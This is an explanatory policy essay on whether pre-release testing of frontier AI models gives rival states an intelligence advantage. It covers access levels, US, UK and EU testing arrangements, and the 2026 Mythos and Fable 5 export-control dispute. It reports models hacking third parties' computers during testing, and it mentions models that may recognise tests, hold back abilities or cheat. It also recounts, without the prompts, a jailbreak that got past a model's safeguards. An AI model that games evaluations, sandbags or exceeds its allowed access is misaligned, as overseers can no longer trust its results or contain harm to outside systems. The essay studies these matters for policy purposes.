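# Whether testing unreleased AI models gives a rival state a meaningful intelligence advantage

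## What is pre-release testing, and who does it now?

In pre-release testing, also called pre-release evaluation, people outside the company that developed an artificial intelligence (AI) model examine it before the public can use it. Government institutes in the United States and Britain do this work, as do private organisations invited by the developers. They look mainly for abilities that could help someone break into computer networks or make chemical or biological weapons, and for gaps in the safeguards meant to stop a model from giving such help.

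People who test an AI model before its release learn things about it that most of the world does not yet know, and this has led to a dispute over which states should be allowed to test. A rival state here means one that competes with the developer's home state in AI and security, as China does with the United States. If an American company showed an unreleased model to Chinese government testers, those testers might gain a head start and learn secrets. The usual reply is that most models become public within months anyway and AI researchers publish much of their work.

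### From training to release

The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A developer makes one by training a very large neural network on text and other data, adjusting the numbers inside it, called weights, until the network predicts the data well. Further training on tasks and on ratings of its answers teaches the network to follow instructions. The result is a set of weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run the model.

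Company staff use a model for coding and other work well before customers do, and some models are only ever used internally. When a company does release a model, it often gives access to selected users first and to wider groups later. This practice predates current worries about hacking. Louise Marie Hurel notes in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a 2026 commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, that OpenAI used the term "staged release" in 2019 for GPT-2, an early language model. Anthropic did something similar in 2026 with Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave a handful of partners access first, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems.

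After a full release, customers usually use the model over the internet, while the company keeps the weights and can shut off a customer's account. Some developers, many of them Chinese, instead release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and the developer cannot take back.

Developers test their own models at every stage. The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), objects that safety claims still rest on tests that companies run themselves or on assessors that companies choose. Outside testers are useful partly because a company with a product to sell has reasons not to look too hard for problems. Governments also know things that companies do not, especially about weapons and foreign hackers' methods, and cannot always share them with a private firm.

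Outsiders can also bring questions that the model was not trained on. A model trained on a test's questions may score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test that the data company Scale AI built with the US government's testing centre. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and Scale kept the data private so that models could not be trained on it. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They got roughly half of the questions right, and the best scored about 67%. The models also answered most of the questions that they had themselves flagged as potentially dangerous, which surprised the research lead.

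Taylor's *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked a third party's computers during testing. An unreleased model can therefore do damage outside the laboratory, which is one argument for letting outsiders examine it early and also a reason to care how securely they test it.

### Levels of access

"Access" can mean anything from reading a document to owning a copy of the model, and the field has no agreed scale for it. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, outside evaluators should get "appropriate access", but the code does not define the phrase, as Hurel notes in her RUSI commentary. She similarly criticizes "trusted partner" and "preview access", terms now used in Washington, as political labels standing in for technical ones. The main forms of access can still be ranked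 by how much the developer hands over.

The least a developer can give an outside reader is a written report of its own test results. An expert reader can judge whether the experiments support the conclusions, compare the scores with those of earlier models, and ask for tests that the developer left out. But the reader cannot find a danger from the report alone if nobody at the company looked for it.

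A tester with black-box access sends the model inputs and reads its outputs, much as a paying customer would. The tester can run secret question sets like DualChem, and can also connect the model to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and give it a long task, such as breaking into a practice network. Results on such tasks depend heavily on the tools and instructions around the model, which engineers call scaffolding. According to Hurel, developers concede that many of their evaluations use harmless stand-ins for the real danger and are sensitive to scaffolding and noise. A low score may therefore reflect a poor set-up, and a tester with only a few days may underrate the model.

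Ordinary black-box access is also limited because public models refuse many dangerous requests, and a refusal does not reveal whether the model could have answered. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around these refusals, so testers want to know what the model can do without them. Developers therefore supply a reduced-safeguard version, which refuses less. Testers can use it to measure directly how much the model would help someone planning a cyberattack, for example. This version is also more dangerous in the wrong hands than the one customers will get.

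A developer can also let the tester read the model's full reasoning. Current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and companies often hide it from customers or show only a summary. A tester who can read all of it can look for signs that the model has recognised the test and is behaving well for that reason, or that it reached a correct answer by cheating.

Output probabilities are another such window. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer *y* to an input *x* is the product of these steps:

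P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model would give a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who sees only finished text needs about 10,000 attempts to have a 63% chance of seeing that answer. If the tester can see the model's probabilities, they can calculate the answer's likelihood by running it through the model once. Such rare answers matter in a product with hundreds of millions of users, who will quickly make 10,000 attempts between them.

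The next level of access lets the tester retrain the model, which is usually called fine-tuning. The developer can run the training on its own machines with examples the tester supplies, so it doesn't have to hand over the weights. The tester can then find out how little training it takes to remove the safeguards. Retraining can also reveal abilities that do not appear under ordinary questioning, either because nobody found the right prompt or because the model is holding back.

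The fullest access a developer can give is a copy of the model's weights. A tester who has the weights can do everything described so far without asking the developer, and can also study the model's internal computations, for example to see whether some pattern of activity accompanies deception. The developer can no longer record what the tester does or end the access. If the copy leaked, a foreign government with the necessary hardware could use the model as well as the developer can. Each of these forms of access also reveals something about how the developer trained the model, and how much it reveals is not always proportional to how useful it is for testing.

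### The American arrangements

The US government's testing body began as the AI Safety Institute, which came out of a 2023 executive order by President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. By late October 2026 it had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but the agreements relevant here were made while it was called CAISI.

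OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these agreements in 2024. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. By then OpenAI and Anthropic were working under updated terms. The fullest public account is NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements cover evaluation before release, assessment after it, and joint research. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by that date, including some of leading unreleased models. The figure seems to include evaluations done after release, so it does not show how many models the centre saw early.

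The announcement is more specific about the depth of access than most documents in this field. Developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, and testing can take place in classified settings. Staff from other parts of government may take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists. The announcement does not mention weights or retraining. NIST says one purpose of the agreements is to give the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". So the United States expects to learn something strategically useful from testing its own companies' models, which makes it harder to argue that a foreign government would learn nothing.

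CAISI's position has since become less settled. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, described a tiny division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. According to PBS News' version, *AP sources* (2026), officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some work still came out. Scale had published DualChem in October, and on 24 November the centre asked for public comment on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on how to measure the help AI gives its users.

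A second American arrangement gives the security agencies a larger role than these agreements do. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directed agencies to build a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the federal government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other "trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with the government. According to the Washington lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an abandoned draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and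 some in the industry wanted 14.

The 30 days come before release to partners, who may have the model for some time before the public does. The government's head start over ordinary users can therefore be much longer than a month. The White House treats a leak as a real possibility even when the tester is the developer's own government. The order makes this access subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and "insider risk", the danger that someone with legitimate access misuses it.

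The scheme is formally voluntary, and the order expressly creates no licence or permit for new models. It is hard to establish how the scheme works in practice. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final but did not disclose the document, the measurements or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration later declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them and reached an agreement with the government that same month (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

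Events also cast some doubt on how voluntary the arrangement is. On 12 June, ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a model of the same class that the company had put on general sale three days earlier. Anthropic could not easily sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access for all customers. In mid-July, *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) noted that the government had lifted the controls after the company added safeguards. That same week, CNBC reported that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could have the newest models (reprinted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official told CNBC that the White House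 does not approve private companies' releases.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain set up its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2023, and the leading American developers have let it test models before release. Microsoft signed an agreement with the institute in 2026, similar to the company's agreement with CAISI, according to Insurance Journal. This access is voluntary, since British law gives the institute no right to test an American company's unreleased models. In the autumn of 2026, it became clear that the companies' goodwill was not enough to secure access either.

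In late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by Politico and Bloomberg. A senior official said the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners saw the models. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI and was offering it only to some American organisations. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, so developers could again give UK AISI early access without going against the US government (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Neither the companies nor the president's representatives had commented by then.

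The official explained that a model that finds software flaws is most useful to whoever has it first, so the White House wanted American networks repaired before anyone else, including allies, could search them for weaknesses. The explanation did not involve distrust of Britain.

The European Union has legislated instead. Article 91 of its AI Act lets the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose models, demand documents and information from developers. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the Commission can request access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. These are investigative powers, and neither article sets a preview period before release, so the Office has no standing right to the kind of early look the American order describes. Hurel, writing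 for RUSI, values the European approach because anyone can read the rules, whereas the American threshold is classified. She adds that developers are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator.

### Allies, independent evaluators and rivals

The same technical access carries different risks depending on who has it. When an ally tests a model, the developer and its home state can expect a warning about any serious flaw, and they can rely on a long relationship if something goes wrong. But allies have their own interests, and the September request shows that the United States did not treat Britain's testers as it treats its own.

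An independent evaluator is usually a small organisation, such as the American nonprofit METR or the British company Apollo Research, working under a contract with the developer. If it breaks the terms, it can lose its access, damage its reputation or be held liable in court. It does not answer to a foreign government, but its staff may be of many nationalities, so a rule like Lutnick's could affect people whose only task was to make a model safer.

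A rival state's testers, by contrast, would report their findings to a government that competes with the host. If that government passed the findings on to its hackers or its own AI companies, a court in San Francisco could do little about it. The host could withhold the next model, but the rival would keep what its testers had already learned.

As of 6 December 2026, no rival state was publicly known to have received pre-release access to a frontier model. China still had no access to Mythos in August, according to Stan's *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and a Chinese request for it had been refused. Much of the American framework is secret, so a confidential arrangement could have gone unreported. The absence of reports is therefore fairly good evidence, but not conclusive.

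Rival states use and study each other's models after release. CAISI has published an evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose open-weight models it could download. In late 2025, by Anthropic's account, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model and scaffolding the group had built to automate most of a hacking operation against about thirty targets. The group did not need pre-release access for that operation. Such access would give a rival an earlier start and, depending on the terms, a version with fewer safeguards or a closer view of the model's workings than any customer gets.

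## Why do governments fear giving a rival early access?

The case officials make against giving a rival state early access has four parts, and the evidence for each differs, though officials often describe a single danger of a powerful model falling into the wrong hands. Testers would learn early that a new ability exists. Their government would have time to prepare before the model reached everyone else. Testers could also use the model for their own purposes during the test. Finally, the model's behaviour might give them clues to how the developer made it.

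### Four separate fears

A warning that something has become possible can be enough to prompt large investments. DeepSeek had always relied on the personal wealth of its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng. After Anthropic released a preview of Mythos to selected partners in April 2026, DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion from outside investors. Yang, Liu and Osawa, writing in The Information, attributed the change to the Mythos preview, citing three people familiar with Liang's thinking. The public announcement seems to have been enough, so a rival does not need access to get a warning. But a tester would have known sooner and could have checked whether Anthropic was exaggerating.

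Early access also gives a rival time to prepare. A government that learns of a new ability the day before release can do very little about it, but with a few months it could repair its networks against the attacks that the model makes easier. The host government might welcome better protection for a rival's hospitals and banks, but its spies would not. *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the London policy institute Chatham House, mentions reports that Anthropic engineers help the National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries. Those operations become harder if the adversary has repaired its systems first.

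Governments also fear that a rival testing a model that is good at hacking could use it against real targets during the test. The tester could slip a real target's code in among the practice exercises, and the developer might not notice. A version with reduced safeguards would make this easier. American officials worried about misuse of Mythos from the start. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported in mid-April that even officials who disliked Anthropic conceded that its tools could help national security, or harm it in the wrong hands.

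A rival's AI companies would benefit more than its hackers from clues to how the developer made the model. The usual worry is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it picks up some of the same abilities. American officials suspect Chinese companies of already doing this with American models. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on developers that had stolen intellectual property, according to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Any customer can collect outputs once a model is on sale, but a tester could start earlier, and would have better material if the developer let them read the model's full reasoning.

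A single test could give the rival all four benefits, and the host could not take back what the testers had learned. The host would also have to agree before it knew how much it was giving away, since the reason for outside testing is that nobody is yet sure what the model can do. The developer could run its own tests first and hold back the most alarming models, but those are the ones that most need outside testing.

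### The request in Singapore

The best-known Chinese request for access came in April 2026, at a closed-door meeting that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, hosted in Singapore. The meeting was a "Track 2" dialogue, an unofficial kind that often prepares the way for talks between governments. A representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic's people there for access to Mythos, and Anthropic said no. The New York Times made the exchange public in May.

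American officials have inferred that the Chinese government was involved. Keegan writes in *China seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model*, a summary of the Times story, that people in Washington interpreted the request as a potential effort to obtain Mythos for Beijing. The officials sound surer in Telecomlive's *'Chinese request' to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which reports that they told the Times Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. Staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy at the White House, were alarmed when they heard about it. Neither summary gives the evidence for the officials' view.

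Their inference is plausible. Chinese think tanks that take part in such meetings often have ties to the state, and an unofficial meeting is a convenient place to make a request that a ministry could later disown. But a researcher working on AI risk would also have had reasons to ask about the most talked-about model of the month. Asking Mythos's makers for it in person also doesn't fit well with a Chinese government plan to get the model in secret.

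Anthropic already had grounds to refuse the request under its existing rules, so its refusal does not show that the company had reached a view on who was behind the request. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the company extended its restrictions to companies with majority Chinese ownership, including their operations abroad. Anthropic argued that foreign subsidiaries could use its technology to further military applications.

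Neither summary describes the request as an offer to test the model's safety. The think tank's representative may only have wanted the access that Project Glasswing's partners already had. The episode is good evidence that people in China wanted the model, but much weaker evidence of what a Chinese tester would do with it under agreed terms.

### The directive of 12 June

Commerce Secretary Lutnick issued his directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two months later. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two shared one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. The government had tested Fable 5 beforehand. A person close to Anthropic said officials had also approved its release, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military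 intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in Dawn.

Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, draws on several outlets' reports to trace the trouble to a warning from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Amazon researchers had used a series of prompts to get Fable 5 to give information about cyberattacks that it should have withheld, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with senior officials. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told the government that the bypass was narrow. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, later said that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing before then about a threat to national security.

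In a letter to Anthropic on 12 June 2026, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the company's models, according to Reuters, which later saw a copy. Export officials call this risk "diversion", meaning that a product leaves its maker lawfully but ends up with someone the government wants to keep it from. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern, which it understood to be a jailbreak.

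Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two powers that Lutnick relied on. A 2018 statute allows the Commerce Department to place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Separate regulations allow the department to tell a particular company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. The firm thought that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the diversion claim some factual basis, but it found no precedent for applying that claim to every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

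The letter also treated remote use of a model as an export. But in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that letting people use software over the internet was not an export, so long as the provider did not hand over the underlying technology or code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the department lacked that power. If Lutnick's reading is correct, an American company would need a licence before letting a Chinese tester query a controlled model, even if the weights never left the company's machines.

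The next day, in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) reported in Semafor that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The suspicion remains unconfirmed, and the report relied on one person familiar with the matter. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it had got in or how the White House had found out. A spokesperson for Anthropic said that officials had not mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls with the company. Nolan wrote in Fortune that the group had used Amazon's jailbreak, but Albergotti's original story does not include this claim.

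Anthropic's tests suggest that the jailbreak provided very little new capability. Amazon's researchers had used it to find several software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Those models included Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, so the jailbreak would have given Chinese hackers nothing they could not already get from a Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and it does not settle whether someone had obtained Mythos 5 itself. But it does weaken the case for treating the jailbreak as an emergency.

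### How the order ended

The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence. His department had evaluated the diversion risks, and he had concluded that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access to that model. Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

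Anthropic also promised the US government expanded early access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, staff to help government testers, and computing power for government research. The dispute therefore ended with deeper pre-release testing by Anthropic's own government. In Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick explained the withdrawal by citing the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. With that wording, he did not give up his claim to the power, so he or a successor could use it again.

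In a letter dated 18 June, members of Congress asked the Commerce Department what facts lay behind the supposed military intelligence risk and whether it had consulted other agencies as the statute required (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one, according to S&P Global (2026). In an interview with Seth (2026), *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*, Jacob Helberg, an undersecretary of state, defended the brief curbs as a way to keep infrastructure safe.

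The directive also hurt people the United States did not want to hurt. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. Chatham House argued that shutting out allies and foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence governments would need in an AI-related crisis, and that restrictions would not fully stop the technology from spreading. These are good objections to a ban on all foreigners, but they have less force against a rule that excludes only a rival's military and intelligence services, the danger Lutnick had described.

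The directive mainly supports the fear that a rival would use the models. By 12 June Anthropic had announced what they could do and put Fable 5 on sale, so early access could have given a rival little advance warning. Albergotti suggested that China might attempt distillation if it had Mythos, but Lutnick's stated reason was military intelligence.

### How Chinese officials see it

Chinese officials, for their part, fear that the United States will use Mythos against China, people familiar with the matter told The Business Times in August. The officials thought that models like Mythos could be used as offensive weapons, and they asked why Anthropic would not let China use them for normal purposes. They were not planning immediate action against American developers, but they were drafting responses in case Washington moved against Chinese ones. The options included sanctions and placement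 on one of China's restricted-entity lists.

If the reports about the National Security Agency are right, this worry is reasonable. It also makes the request in Singapore look less sinister, since a government that expects to be attacked with a new tool has a defensive reason to examine it. But the same access would also help with offence. A tester who learns how the model breaks into a Chinese power company learns something about breaking into an American one, and the host cannot reliably tell whether the tester's purpose is defence or attack.

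Like the US government, the Chinese government wants to keep some of its technology from foreigners, and it has drafted export controls on 23 AI-related technologies. A Chinese company that wanted American testers to examine its unreleased models might have to satisfy its own government first.

### Talks between the two governments

Despite these fears, the US and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold a new round of talks on AI safety. Some former American officials support such talks on security grounds. Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, told an Asia Society event in July that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going". She argued that if Americans stayed away, they would have no chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security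 interests* (Chow, 2026) reported her remarks.

If American officials can learn about Chinese successes and failures through talks, as Chu argues, then Chinese officials can learn about American ones too. She evidently thinks the talks are still worthwhile for the United States, and they may well be, since Washington can choose what its delegates disclose. It has less control over what a tester discovers, which may include an ability that the developer itself did not know about.

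The talks have moved slowly. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at the White House in September to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI, and to a channel for reporting serious incidents. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the next exchange was due by November. Trump also said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

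In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the two sides expected "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His speech put pre-release testing on the agenda between the two rivals, but he described an exchange of methods and did not propose that either country test the other's models.

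Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November but announced little of substance. According to the Chinese government's summary, both sides promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" (China Money Network, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported the same day that the dispute over American restrictions on AI chips remained open. Washington had tightened those restrictions shortly before the summit.

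One article, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), reports a more specific result, that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for managing AI safety. If this is right, Trump had moved some way from his position in September. But BigGo Finance is a minor outlet, and the Chinese summary, as China Money Network reports it, is much vaguer. The phrase supports few conclusions until one of the governments publishes what it means.

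Exchanging methods gives away far less than exchanging models. American officials could explain to Chinese ones how to write a chemistry test like DualChem, how to grade the answers and what score should cause concern. Each country would then run the test on its own models. Neither could use the other's models or train on their outputs, and neither would have to disclose its scores.

An exchange of methods can still give some warning. If a government proposes a detailed test for an ability no public model has yet shown, the other side could infer that it expects to see that ability soon or already has. Disclosing scores would reveal more. So would a message through the incident channel that an unreleased model had broken into a third party's computers, since it would reveal that such a model exists. How much the message helped would depend on whether the recipient could act on it before the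 news became public.

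## When does early information amount to an advantage?

Early information about an unreleased AI model gives a rival government an advantage only if three things are true. Its testers must be able to learn the information from the test. The government must not already have it from spies, published papers or its own research. And the government must be able to act on it before everyone else has it.

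In 1982, a National Academies panel proposed a similar test in *Scientific Communication and National Security*, a report on whether the Soviet Union was profiting from open American science. The panel wanted university research to stay unrestricted unless the technology met all four of its criteria. The technology had to be developing rapidly, with a short path from basic science to application. It had to have direct military uses, or have both civilian and military uses and involve production techniques. Its transfer had to give the Soviet Union a significant near-term military advantage. And the United States had to be the only source, apart from friendly countries with equally secure controls.

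The National Academies panel found that much of the technology that reached the Soviet Union had done little harm, either because the United States had no monopoly on it or because it had little military use, but that a significant part had done real damage. The panel also expected Soviet weapons designers to be slow to use new science, because they were conservative and secrecy separated them from the researchers who understood it best. That is less reassuring today, because hackers and AI companies can try new ideas much faster than a Soviet weapons bureau could.

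### A simple formula

A short formula can combine the three conditions. It is an illustration that does not come from the literature, and the numbers in the examples are invented.

A = q(1 − p) × v × max(0, L − R)

A is the advantage that a rival can expect from one piece of information. Testing reveals the information with probability q, and the rival already has it from another source with probability p, so the rival learns something new with probability q(1 − p). Each day of exclusive use is worth v, in arbitrary points. The lead time, L, is the number of days between when the tester learns something and when the rival learns it anyway. The response time, R, is the number of days the rival needs to turn the information into a useful action. If R is longer than L, the last term is zero and so is the advantage.

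| Item | q | p | v | L | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 90 | 0 |
| Unpatched software flaw | 0.3 | 0.1 | 20 | 30 | 2 | 151 |
| Unpublished training method | 0.02 | 0.4 | 50 | 300 | 120 | 108 |

Suppose a rival's testers give an unreleased model a chemistry test, and it scores far above any public model. The testers are almost certain to learn the score, though their government may well have guessed it from earlier models. The developer will publish the score in 60 days. If the government needs 90 days to approve more money for its own laboratories, it gains nothing from knowing the score early. An AI company that could move a research team in 20 days would have 40 days to use the score before publication, a slight advantage worth 19 points.

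In the second example, the model finds during the test a zero-day vulnerability, a software flaw that the maker does not know about and so has not fixed. Skilled attackers might need only two days to exploit it. The lead time ends when the software's users install a fix, whether or not the developer has released the model by then. If users install the fix after 30 days, the advantage is 151 points. If the testers have to report the flaw immediately and users have the fix within five days, the advantage falls to 16 points. The host can therefore remove most of the advantage without restricting the test, as long as it learns of the flaw and the software's maker fixes it quickly.

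The training method is much harder to discover, because someone who sees only a model's answers has little chance of working out how it was trained. Other companies may also be close to the same idea. But if the testers discover it, they could have it for most of a year before it becomes known. Their country's companies would need perhaps four months to use it in a model, which leaves 180 days. The expected advantage is 108 points, less than for the flaw, but it comes from about one chance in 80 of gaining 9,000 points, while the flaw offers roughly one chance in four of gaining 560. A host that could absorb a small loss but not a large one might sensibly worry more about the training method.

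The level of access mainly affects q. If letting the testers read the model's full reasoning raised q from 0.02 to 0.1, the expected advantage from the training method would rise from 108 points to 540. Contact with the developer's staff matters too. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators who work for several companies could inadvertently carry tacit knowledge (practical skill that is hard to write down) from one to another. The National Academies panel thought that people rarely acquire such know-how from writing or brief conversations and need long, hands-on contact to learn it. If so, testers would pick up very little of it in a week of remote testing but could pick up a good deal in months at the developer's offices.

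The least reliable number is v, because nobody has a good way to compare a day's use of a software flaw with a day's use of a training method. The ranking in the table therefore means little. The formula is more useful for finding cases where the advantage is close to zero.

### What the formula leaves out

An estimate of zero advantage can be wrong when the release date is uncertain. Suppose the chemistry score has a 75% chance of becoming public after 30 days and a 25% chance of staying secret for 150 days because the developer delays the release. The average lead time is still 60 days, less than the 90 days a government needs before it can use the score. But a delay would give the government 60 days of use, so its expected use is 15 days, worth about seven points. Developers are most likely to delay the models that worry them, which are also the ones a rival would most like to know about.

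The formula also gives each day of exclusive use the same value. But intelligence agencies can keep a software flaw for a crisis, when a single day's use might be worth more than a year's at any other time. If the host knows what the rival has learned, it can prepare, and the rival loses some of the value of surprise.

A state can use some information without developing new technology or mounting an operation. A government negotiating over chip exports would benefit from knowing whether the other side's next model is a breakthrough or a disappointment. It could use that knowledge at the next meeting, so the response time is close to zero. If the developer then shelves the model, the public may never learn what the testers found.

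Early results can also help a rival choose what to work on. A laboratory with five promising ideas and enough computing power for two would benefit from knowing which one had worked elsewhere. It might also save months by learning that the host's new model still fails at a task. These benefits can last long after the model's release, since the laboratory has already spent its money on better projects. The formula leaves out benefits that come after the lead time ends, which is probably its most serious omission for this kind of information.

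The rival's gain does not always equal the host's loss, for example when the rival uses a warning only to repair its own civilian networks.

### Why states refuse inspections

Arms control raises a similar problem. Two rivals that agreed to limit their weapons could keep the same balance of power and save a great deal of money, yet such agreements are rare. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections could ease the fear of cheating usually blamed for this, but that states often refuse them because inspectors would learn too much. Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state.

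In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it. The chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period is λ, and τ is the chance that the watcher detects the attempt. Arming costs k, and δ is the weight that the states give to the next period compared with the present one. G stands for how much better off the arming state would be with the new weapons than under punishment for cheating. S is what the two sides save together by avoiding an arms race or war. If the state can arm only covertly, it will keep to the deal when

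δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. On the left, cheating is discovered either because the new weapons appear, with probability λ, or because the watcher notices a failed attempt, with probability τ(1 − λ). The cheater then loses its reward for complying, which is at most S. The greater the temptation, the higher τ must be, so there is a minimum level of monitoring.

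There is also a maximum level of openness, because inspectors may learn things that would help their own side in a war or an arms race. Above that level, the watching state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, the two sides could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, and the monitoring would never need to be perfect.

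Iraq is their clearest example of the trade-off. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, especially of Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that protected him. Inspectors had good reason to look there, because the same office had hidden the weapons programmes. But the United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the Central Intelligence Agency had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Many American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

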